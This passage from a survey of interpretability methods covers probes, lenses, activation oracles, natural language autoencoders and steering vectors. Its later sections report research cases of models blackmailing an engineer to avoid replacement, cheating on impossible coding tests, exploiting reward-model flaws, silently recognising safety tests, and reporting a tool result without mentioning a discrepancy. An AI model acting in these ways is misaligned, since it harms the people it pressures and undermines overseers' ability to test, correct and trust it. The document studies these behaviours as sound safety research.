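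Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes what the probing tests measure. He argues that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers, because nothing guarantees that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. He also attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems, and more to controlling a known concept without data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies relied on gender. Marks and colleagues read the features' labels to find those related to gender, then switched them off, without using any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but not that the general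 approach is mistaken.

A failed probe doesn't refute a sparse autoencoder's features. Still, if the features were the concepts the model uses, it would be surprising that they have so rarely been the best tool for any task.

### Concepts with many members

A single direction may not cover all the members of a concept such as "animal". In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for finding the region of activation space that belongs to such a concept, using four models and six concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week. For each method, they drew random points from the region it found and mixed them into the model's activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. A judge model then graded whether the answers mentioned the concept, read fluently, followed the prompt and covered a variety of members. Steering toward "animal" that produced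 only mentions of cats would score poorly on variety. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the four grades is low.

On Gemma 3 1B, SAE features scored 0.99, about the same as asking the model to mention the concept (0.98). The best method scored 1.59. It started from the average activation of the whole concept and moved along the differences between the averages of its members. On the larger models, prompting generally did best.

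The comparison somewhat disadvantages SAEs because their points were centred on zero, whereas the best methods drew points around the concept's average activation. Drawing random points around that average, without any learned directions, was enough to score 1.39 on Gemma 3 1B, and other methods also did worse when centred on zero. Much of the SAEs' deficit may therefore reflect how the researchers used the features. On the larger models, random points did much worse, so the directions mattered there too.

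### Models built around named concepts

Developers could train a model to use concepts instead of looking for them in a finished model. Bricken and colleagues gave up on one version of this idea in 2023. They had forced models to activate very few neurons at a time, which prevents superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

*Towards Monosemanticity* uses a model with one neuron to explain why a neuron can end up with more than one meaning. The neuron is either on or off, and four equally common inputs each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for the first input, the model gets that word right but has to guess among three words for the other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the inputs, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next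 word therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained with concept labels. The company Guide Labs first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens of text. It then trained Steerling-8B, which has an extra module just before the final matrix that scores the vocabulary. The module expresses the last activation as a sum of directions for named concepts, plus a remainder that the names don't cover. Because the final step is only a multiplication, each word's score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and from the remainder. A user can suppress a concept by reducing its term in the sum.

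The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. It reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow across a thousandfold range of training compute. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder, although the company designed these measures for its own architecture.

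Steerling-8B shows that a language model can route much of its prediction through named concepts and still work well. Ordinary models may not do the same, because Steerling-8B's training rewarded named directions and ordinary training doesn't. The result does weaken one argument against finding concepts in ordinary models, which is that a capable model must organise its predictions in a way people can't follow. But it does so only for the last step, because the layers before the concept module are those of a normal transformer, and the names don't show how those layers determine which concepts apply.

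## Translating activations into words

Some methods turn an activation into text, while probes return scores and sparse autoencoders return unlabeled features. The simplest text-producing methods reuse the model's own output vocabulary, and newer ones train a second language model to describe the activation or answer questions about it.

### Reading a middle layer through the vocabulary

A transformer's last step turns the final vector into a score for every token. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied that step to vectors from earlier layers, a method now known as the logit lens. It lists the tokens with the highest scores in

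W_U · norm(h)

where h is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the matrix that scores the vocabulary. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. This works well near the end of the model but often produces nonsense earlier on, because earlier layers may store the same information in a different form.

Suppose the last layer represents "Paris" as (1, 0), a middle layer represents it as (0, 1), and the layers in between swap the two numbers. The logit lens then gives "Paris" a score of 0 at the middle layer, even though the activation there represents only "Paris". A better lens would swap the numbers before scoring the vocabulary.

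The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates this correction for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The derivative is a matrix that describes how small changes in the middle vector affect the final one, at the same position or a later one. Averaging it over 1,000 texts captures what an activation generally makes the model likely to say, rather than its effect in one context. The researchers then read the top tokens from W_U · norm(J h). An older method, the tuned lens, uses a correction fitted to match the model's final prediction. They found that it tends to show the final answer too early and miss the intermediate steps.

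In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the model's middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

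A word may appear in the readout even when the model doesn't use it for the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the task was to name a famous author in that language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the named author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in Spanish.

The J-lens also leaves most of the activation untranslated. At any layer, the 25 or so words that are meaningfully active account for at most 10% of the variance. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls it a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but notes that it reveals little about how the model computes the variables it finds. A set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache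 and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

### Asking questions about an activation

Researchers can make a model describe its own activation in sentences, which can express ideas that a list of words can't, such as "the user is probably lying about their age". In Patchscopes, a method Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers save an activation from one run, start a second run on a prompt such as "Tell me about x", and replace the activation at "x" with the saved one. If the saved activation came from "Paris", the model may then describe the city.

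Fine-tuning a model for this task works considerably better. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained copies of four models, including Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer questions about activations from each copy's original. They used LoRA, which learns a small addition to the weights instead of changing them all. The roughly one million training examples included questions about the contents of a hidden system prompt and about which tokens came before or after the activation. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours of GPU time.

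Oracles are convenient because researchers can ask about the property that interests them, but the question may suggest an answer. Researchers at Anthropic found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its oracle must choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", and the researchers average over both orders in case its answers are biased towards the last option.

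Vague answers are another problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. Oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the activation lacks it.

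### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, but nobody has a correct description of an arbitrary activation to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this problem by counting a description as good if another model can rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbaliser that writes the description and a reconstructor that reads it. Anthropic trained them as follows:

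1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.
2. The verbaliser then receives new activations. Each one takes the place of a word's vector in a fixed prompt, and the verbaliser writes a description.
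3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, turns the description back into a vector.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, adjusts the verbaliser. The reward is higher the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. The reconstructor learns at the same time by ordinary regression, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in step 1.

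The researchers report the fraction of variance explained. If guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, this fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after step 1 alone, and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

This score does not require the description to make sense to people. In some early runs without step 1, the text became garbled while the score rose. To check whether the finished NLAs' descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

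The researchers also set five tasks for which they knew some of what the activations should contain. All three NLAs improved on these tasks during training, though sometimes not by much. On the classification task, for example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. They note that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results don't show that NLAs reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

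The descriptions contained many false details, at a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often correct than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and used other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggested.

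An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian even before the first plausible cue, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which traces how learned features influence an output, supported this.

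In a third check, researchers edited the description of an activation from Opus 4.6, taken when the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references to mouse references, rebuilt activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the real activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is better evidence than a high reconstruction score, because the change in output matched the change in wording.

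### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A safety test is less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning did not mention a test. However, an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

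Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

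Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, using a vector derived from prompts that did or didn't mention testing. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some differences were within noise.

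These checks make it likely that the descriptions track something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the descriptions could be tracking the artificial style of the prompts, or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested. The grading criteria strengthen this objection, because a remark that a task was "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness. A model could recognise the format of a well-known set of programming problems without concluding that its current task is a test.

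The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, and descriptions of tokens right next to an expression of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compares NLAs with two other methods, asking the model directly and answering questions from its activations. Those two seemed to capture similar information, while NLAs seemed to capture something different. All three methods failed in some cases.

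Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model whose odd behaviour had a known cause. This version of Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models used for training, after being trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of them. AI agents with an NLA could trace the behaviour to this cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But descriptions from an NLA for a later layer never mentioned reward models. The verbaliser was also a copy of the altered model, so information about the fictional study might have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

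### When the translator supplies the answer

The same worry applies to every method that uses a language model as a translator. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested it by giving the translator the original text instead of the activations. On some of the tasks used to evaluate these methods, the translator did no better with the activations than with the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could even succeed by reconstructing the text from an activation and then answering from that text.

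A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are accurate. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "mouse" for "rabbit" and "rabbit" for "mouse", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The score would be unchanged, but every description of a rabbit would mislead people. Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. He also cites a natural language autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions and rebuilt activations almost as well as a standard one, though judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

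Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a reader distinguish true accounts of a conversation from false ones. A language model read an NLA's description of one activation from near the end of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B, and had to pick the true account from a list. The scores are the proportion of false accounts that the true one beat, with ties counting as half:

| What the judge read | False accounts came from other conversations | False accounts changed one or two details |
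|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 0.857 | 0.615 |
| The conversation itself | 0.970 | 0.999 |

Even the 0.615 overstates how much the descriptions helped, because the judge scored 0.563 with a description from the wrong conversation. For Gemma 3 12B, the descriptions helped about twice as much, but still far less than the conversation itself. An activation oracle and the logit lens also helped less than the conversation, although the oracle received only a generic request to describe the text.

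It may be unfair to expect one activation to preserve every detail of a conversation. A linear probe on the same activations also struggled to distinguish the altered accounts, so much of the detail may be missing from the activation or hard to extract. But in a separate test of whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, a probe could find information that the descriptions mostly left out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood reports a similar gap. On one dataset, a probe predicted whether an influence had changed the answer with an AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the NLA's text.

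The training method may explain why. An audit in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that an NLA's reconstruction score depends on the gist of its descriptions, not their wording. If the gist is enough to rebuild most of an activation, training does little to make the verbaliser's details accurate.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the best evidence that NLAs can add something to the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. The model guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

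This is hard to explain as guessing from context, since the verbaliser never received the text. However, the verbaliser had extra training, some of it on examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned to draw inferences that the original Qwen3-8B doesn't make. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the descriptions revealed information that was missing from Qwen3-8B's answers but that a more capable model could infer from the text.

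The descriptions could also be wrong and inconsistent. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, one description mentioned both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. When descriptions made conflicting claims about an author, Bazzani and Mossing had the judge keep the claims separate and gave partial credit, so the judge couldn't choose whichever claim seemed most likely.

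Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones near the end of training substantially improved accuracy. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. The description of the Korean-language event, for instance, no longer named the wrong universities and said only that the setting was probably a university. The reward also ignored claims about the model's inner state, because the judge couldn't check them. Auditors care most about these claims, and better accuracy on facts about the text doesn't show that these claims are true.

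Longer training didn't reliably help. All the evaluations that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when books were written and how the model solved maths problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may lose details useful to an auditor and gain others that are more useful for reconstructing the activation. In a related experiment, a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description, explained 64% of the variance.

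## Whether the model uses what can be decoded

A probe can correctly detect information in an activation that the model never uses. Suppose the third number in an activation is 1 for French texts and 0 for all others, but every later weight that multiplies this number is zero. A probe would detect French perfectly, yet changing the number would not affect the model's output. Something similar can easily happen in a transformer's residual stream, where a probe may still find information many layers after the last layer that uses it.

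Researchers therefore change the activation and observe the output. They can erase a concept, swap in its value from another input, or add more of it. For example, let b = (3, 1, 2) be the activation to change, s = (5, 4, 0) the activation for another input, and R = (0.6, 0.8, 0) the supposed direction for a concept. R has length 1, so the concept's value in b is the dot product Rb = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and its value in s is 6.2.

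| Intervention | Formula | New activation | Value along R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | b | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 |
| Erasure | b − RᵀRb | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 |
| Swap | b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb) | (5.16, 3.88, 2) | 6.2 |
| Addition, strength 5 | b + 5Rᵀ | (6, 5, 2) | 7.6 |

Rᵀ is R written as a column, and multiplying a value by it gives a vector. For the swap, the values differ by 6.2 − 2.6 = 3.6, and 3.6 times R is (2.16, 2.88, 0). Adding this to b gives (5.16, 3.88, 2). The third number stays at 2, although it is 0 in s, because R's third entry is 0.

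### Erasing a concept

Erasure is the deletion test that Harding proposed. If the model uses a concept, removing it should make the model worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical and other properties from BERT's activations just before the step that predicts words. Removing one direction usually isn't enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another. They therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe could do little better than guess the most common label.

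Removing hundreds of directions could damage the model no matter what those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
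| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

Parts of speech and the starts of phrases were both easy to decode, but only erasing parts of speech hurt the model's performance. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure (correlation 0.085), though six are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

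Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the evidence for this is weaker. Erasing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing as many at random was nearly as harmful. The researchers also retrained the prediction step with the correct labels supplied alongside the damaged activations. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

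The result for phrases depends on the task. BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which makes prediction easy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, accuracy was 58%. Erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for random removal. BERT's last step therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden, and earlier layers may use them more.

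A model may still perform well after a concept is erased, even though it normally uses that concept. Linear erasure can leave behind information that is encoded nonlinearly, such as the colour of a disc in the Othello network, and a later MLP could still compute it. Other components can also compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled others.

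### Swapping a concept between two runs

In an interchange intervention, or activation patching, researchers set the concept to a value it took on another real input and predict the particular output that should follow if the model uses the concept. The oldest form replaces whole neurons or layers, which is too coarse if a concept is a direction across many neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to find the direction. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in the sense that both match or neither does. For example, the answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and "false" for A, B, C, C. They suspected that the network first checks each pair and then compares the results. To test this, the method learns R as follows:

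1. Choose a variable in the suspected algorithm, such as whether the first pair matches.
2. Take two inputs, such as A, B, C, C (the base) and D, D, E, F (the source). Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if the variable had its value from the source. Here the first pair would now count as matching, so the answer would change from "false" to "true".
3. Run both inputs through the network, swap the base activation's value along R for the source's, and let the remaining layers finish.
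4. Use gradient descent to adjust R so that the output gets closer to the algorithm's answer. The network's weights stay frozen. If the variable needs several dimensions, R has several rows, which must stay perpendicular and of length 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Chance is about 50%. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, swapping both variables scored 100%, while the best score for groups of individual neurons was 73%. These scores come from the pairs used to learn R.

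Swaps can work every time even when a subspace doesn't encode the variable it is thought to encode. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differ in a single word. In one layer, swapping the supposed variable "the first word implies the second", as "taxi" implies "car", worked every time. But a second search split the same subspace into one part for each word's identity, and swaps of word identity were 97% to 98% accurate, which showed that the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the equality network, which is good evidence that the network did represent whether a pair matches.

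*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn how many dimensions to swap, and applied it to Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Interchange accuracy on a simple reasoning task was around 85%, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. The restriction to rotations matters because a search that allowed arbitrary mappings could fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

### Waking a dormant pathway

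Makelov and colleagues objected that a swap can produce the right output through a route the model doesn't normally use. They illustrated this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The input reaches the output only through the third number, because the first isn't used and the second is always zero.

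With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the third number changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) has the same effect, even though that direction doesn't involve the third number. This swap turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first number differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the swap uses that difference to push the second number away from zero. The second number is a dormant pathway, meaning that it could affect the output but never does in a normal run.

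They then looked for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and the model has to name the person John gives a bottle of milk to. Earlier work had traced how the model picks "Mary" and found that it relies on the order of the names, with no significant role for the MLP in the ninth layer. Distributed alignment search still found a direction in that MLP that, when swapped, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. Replacing all of the MLP's neuron values increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the swap reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

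A direction in the residual stream, taken after the same layer, passed this test. Swapping it reduced the preference by 141%, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. With the ignored part removed, the reduction was still 128%. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept that swapping directions can find real variables. They think the residual stream is safer to search than the MLP's neurons, because about three-quarters of the dimensions in a GPT-2 MLP have no effect on its output.

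In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the method's inventors, argue that the supposed illusions are simply facts about how networks distribute information. Inputs normally cause some variation in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction may include some of that variation.

They support this with the copying network. Everyone agrees that the direction for the third number is faithful, but when they remove its ignored part, a swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject it. However, they leave the trimmed direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a swap requires, makes the output 5 again. The illusory direction also passes once trimmed and rescaled, because the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and trimming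 turns both candidates into it. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues have a better argument about the GPT-2 result. The swap in the MLP made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. The model's preference for the correct name can halve without changing its choice, as when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and pointed out that models often combine signals from several components, so three components with an effect of this size would change the answer. They also tested whether directions for facts were illusory, but they learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the source's answer.

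The two camps are closer than you would guess from the titles. Atticus Geiger, one of the method's inventors, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) provide a more general check by comparing the learned swap with copying the entire activation from the source. Copying everything involves no learning, so its effect must come from the network. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

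Suppose the source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the output score is the sum of both numbers. Swapping the whole activation raises the score by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) adds (0.85, 0.35), which raises the score by 1.2. The extra effect comes from the second number, which the two inputs don't even differ in. In general, if θ is the angle between the change in the activation and the direction that the output reads, the best single direction has

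½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. This is 1.2 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees the whole swap does nothing, but a part can still have an effect, which is the dormant pathway again.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete film reviews with "great" or "terrible". Swapping the entire activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the review. Swapping it only along a single direction, found by distributed alignment search, had three times that effect, close to the 3.14 that the angle predicts.

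Much of this excess came from the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding R for making the source's answer more likely, even after the effect exceeds what a real change of input would cause. Training R to match the effect of a real change of input removed most of the excess. With the usual objective, learned directions also had effects at places inside the models where copying the entire activation had no significant effect.

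By this standard, the GPT-2 MLP result gives clear reason for caution, since swapping one direction reduced the preference by 47% while swapping the whole MLP activation didn't reduce it at all. The direction's effect doesn't show what the MLP contributes in a normal run, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. Even in the residual stream, where the method succeeded, swapping the direction had more effect than swapping the whole activation (141% against 124%). The swap therefore probably exaggerates that direction's role in a normal run, though the direction does seem to have one.

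### Adding a concept

Addition is the simplest of the three interventions because it needs neither a second input nor a theory of the algorithm. A researcher can build a steering vector by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one activation from the other. Averaging over many pairs removes much of the incidental difference between prompts. The researcher then adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model responds to a new prompt.

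The most detailed recent study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), used a version of this method. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed from these vectors the main directions of variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text.

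The emotion vectors responded to more than emotional words. In the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", raising only the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed how strongly the vectors were active.

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers had it choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's ordinary activation had predicted the model's preferences. Together, the two results are better evidence than either alone, because a vector with an arbitrary effect would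 be unlikely to match the ordinary pattern.

The researchers also ran a version of the blackmail test on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' typical size raised this to 72%, while subtracting it or adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. On programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. In one example of cheating, the model's text showed no clear sign of desperation.

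Other emotions had effects that don't fit a simple scale from good to bad. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. A small amount of the "angry" vector increased it, but a large amount reduced it, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. These differences make it less likely that the vectors merely disrupt the model. As Sofroniew and colleagues stress, they don't imply that the model feels anything.

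To test whether models can detect changes to their own activations, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for known concepts and asked the models about their internal states. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the result in open models.

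Naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection by itself, since a vector for "oceans" should make the word "ocean" more likely anyway. The model's report that something is there is more interesting. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, so the models weren't simply agreeing with the question. Detection was strongest when the model answered as its trained assistant character. Still, a model could detect that its activations are unusual without having access to what they mean, so only trials where it both detects the vector and names the right concept are evidence of that access. The experiment shows that later layers can, at least sometimes, turn the added vector into the name of the right concept.

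### From steering back to the original computation

Successful steering proves that the layers after the intervention respond to a direction, but not that the model normally sends information along it. In the copying network, adding 1 to the second number always raises the output by 2, even though that number is zero for every input. Someone who knew only the steering result might conclude that the network uses the second number to represent its input.

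Ordinary runs can provide some evidence that the model uses a direction. In the blackmail study, before the model began its answer, the "desperate" vector was more active on versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail. A dormant direction wouldn't vary this way, but the study compared only six versions, which presumably differed in other ways too. Subtracting the vector is also inconclusive, because it removes a fixed amount rather than the amount present, and may push the activation below any level that occurs naturally. A closer test would swap the vector's value between two versions of the prompt and check whether the rate of blackmail changes as it does between those versions. The change should also be no larger than the change from swapping the entire activation.

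An engineer who only wants a model to blackmail less may not need this test, since an edit that works through a dormant pathway could be just as effective as one that works through a pathway the model normally uses. But then the edit's success would not depend on the meaning the activation normally carries, and that meaning was *ReFT*'s reason for editing activations instead of weights.

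## Controls with random networks and rival explanations

A method for finding learned concepts should find few or none in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can check this by giving a network random weights, or by randomising the part of the method that supposedly finds the concepts. Several popular methods score nearly as well under these conditions as they do normally.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

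In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, with the nominal task of judging their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content, because the analysis involved so many tests. If researchers test 10,000 small volumes of brain and accept any result that chance would produce once in a thousand tries, about ten will pass even when there is no brain activity.

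*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Its demonstration used BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations.

The analogy is imperfect because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas a random network receives the text. A probe that succeeds on a random network may therefore have found real information, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned it.

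### Why random networks carry readable information

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models give different texts different activations, before and throughout training. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models, and could rebuild the exact input from the activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof, and the remaining difficulty is computing the text efficiently.

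The activations at all positions, taken together, therefore carry exactly as much information about any concept as the text does. Training can change only the format of this information and how the network uses it, and can't add to it.

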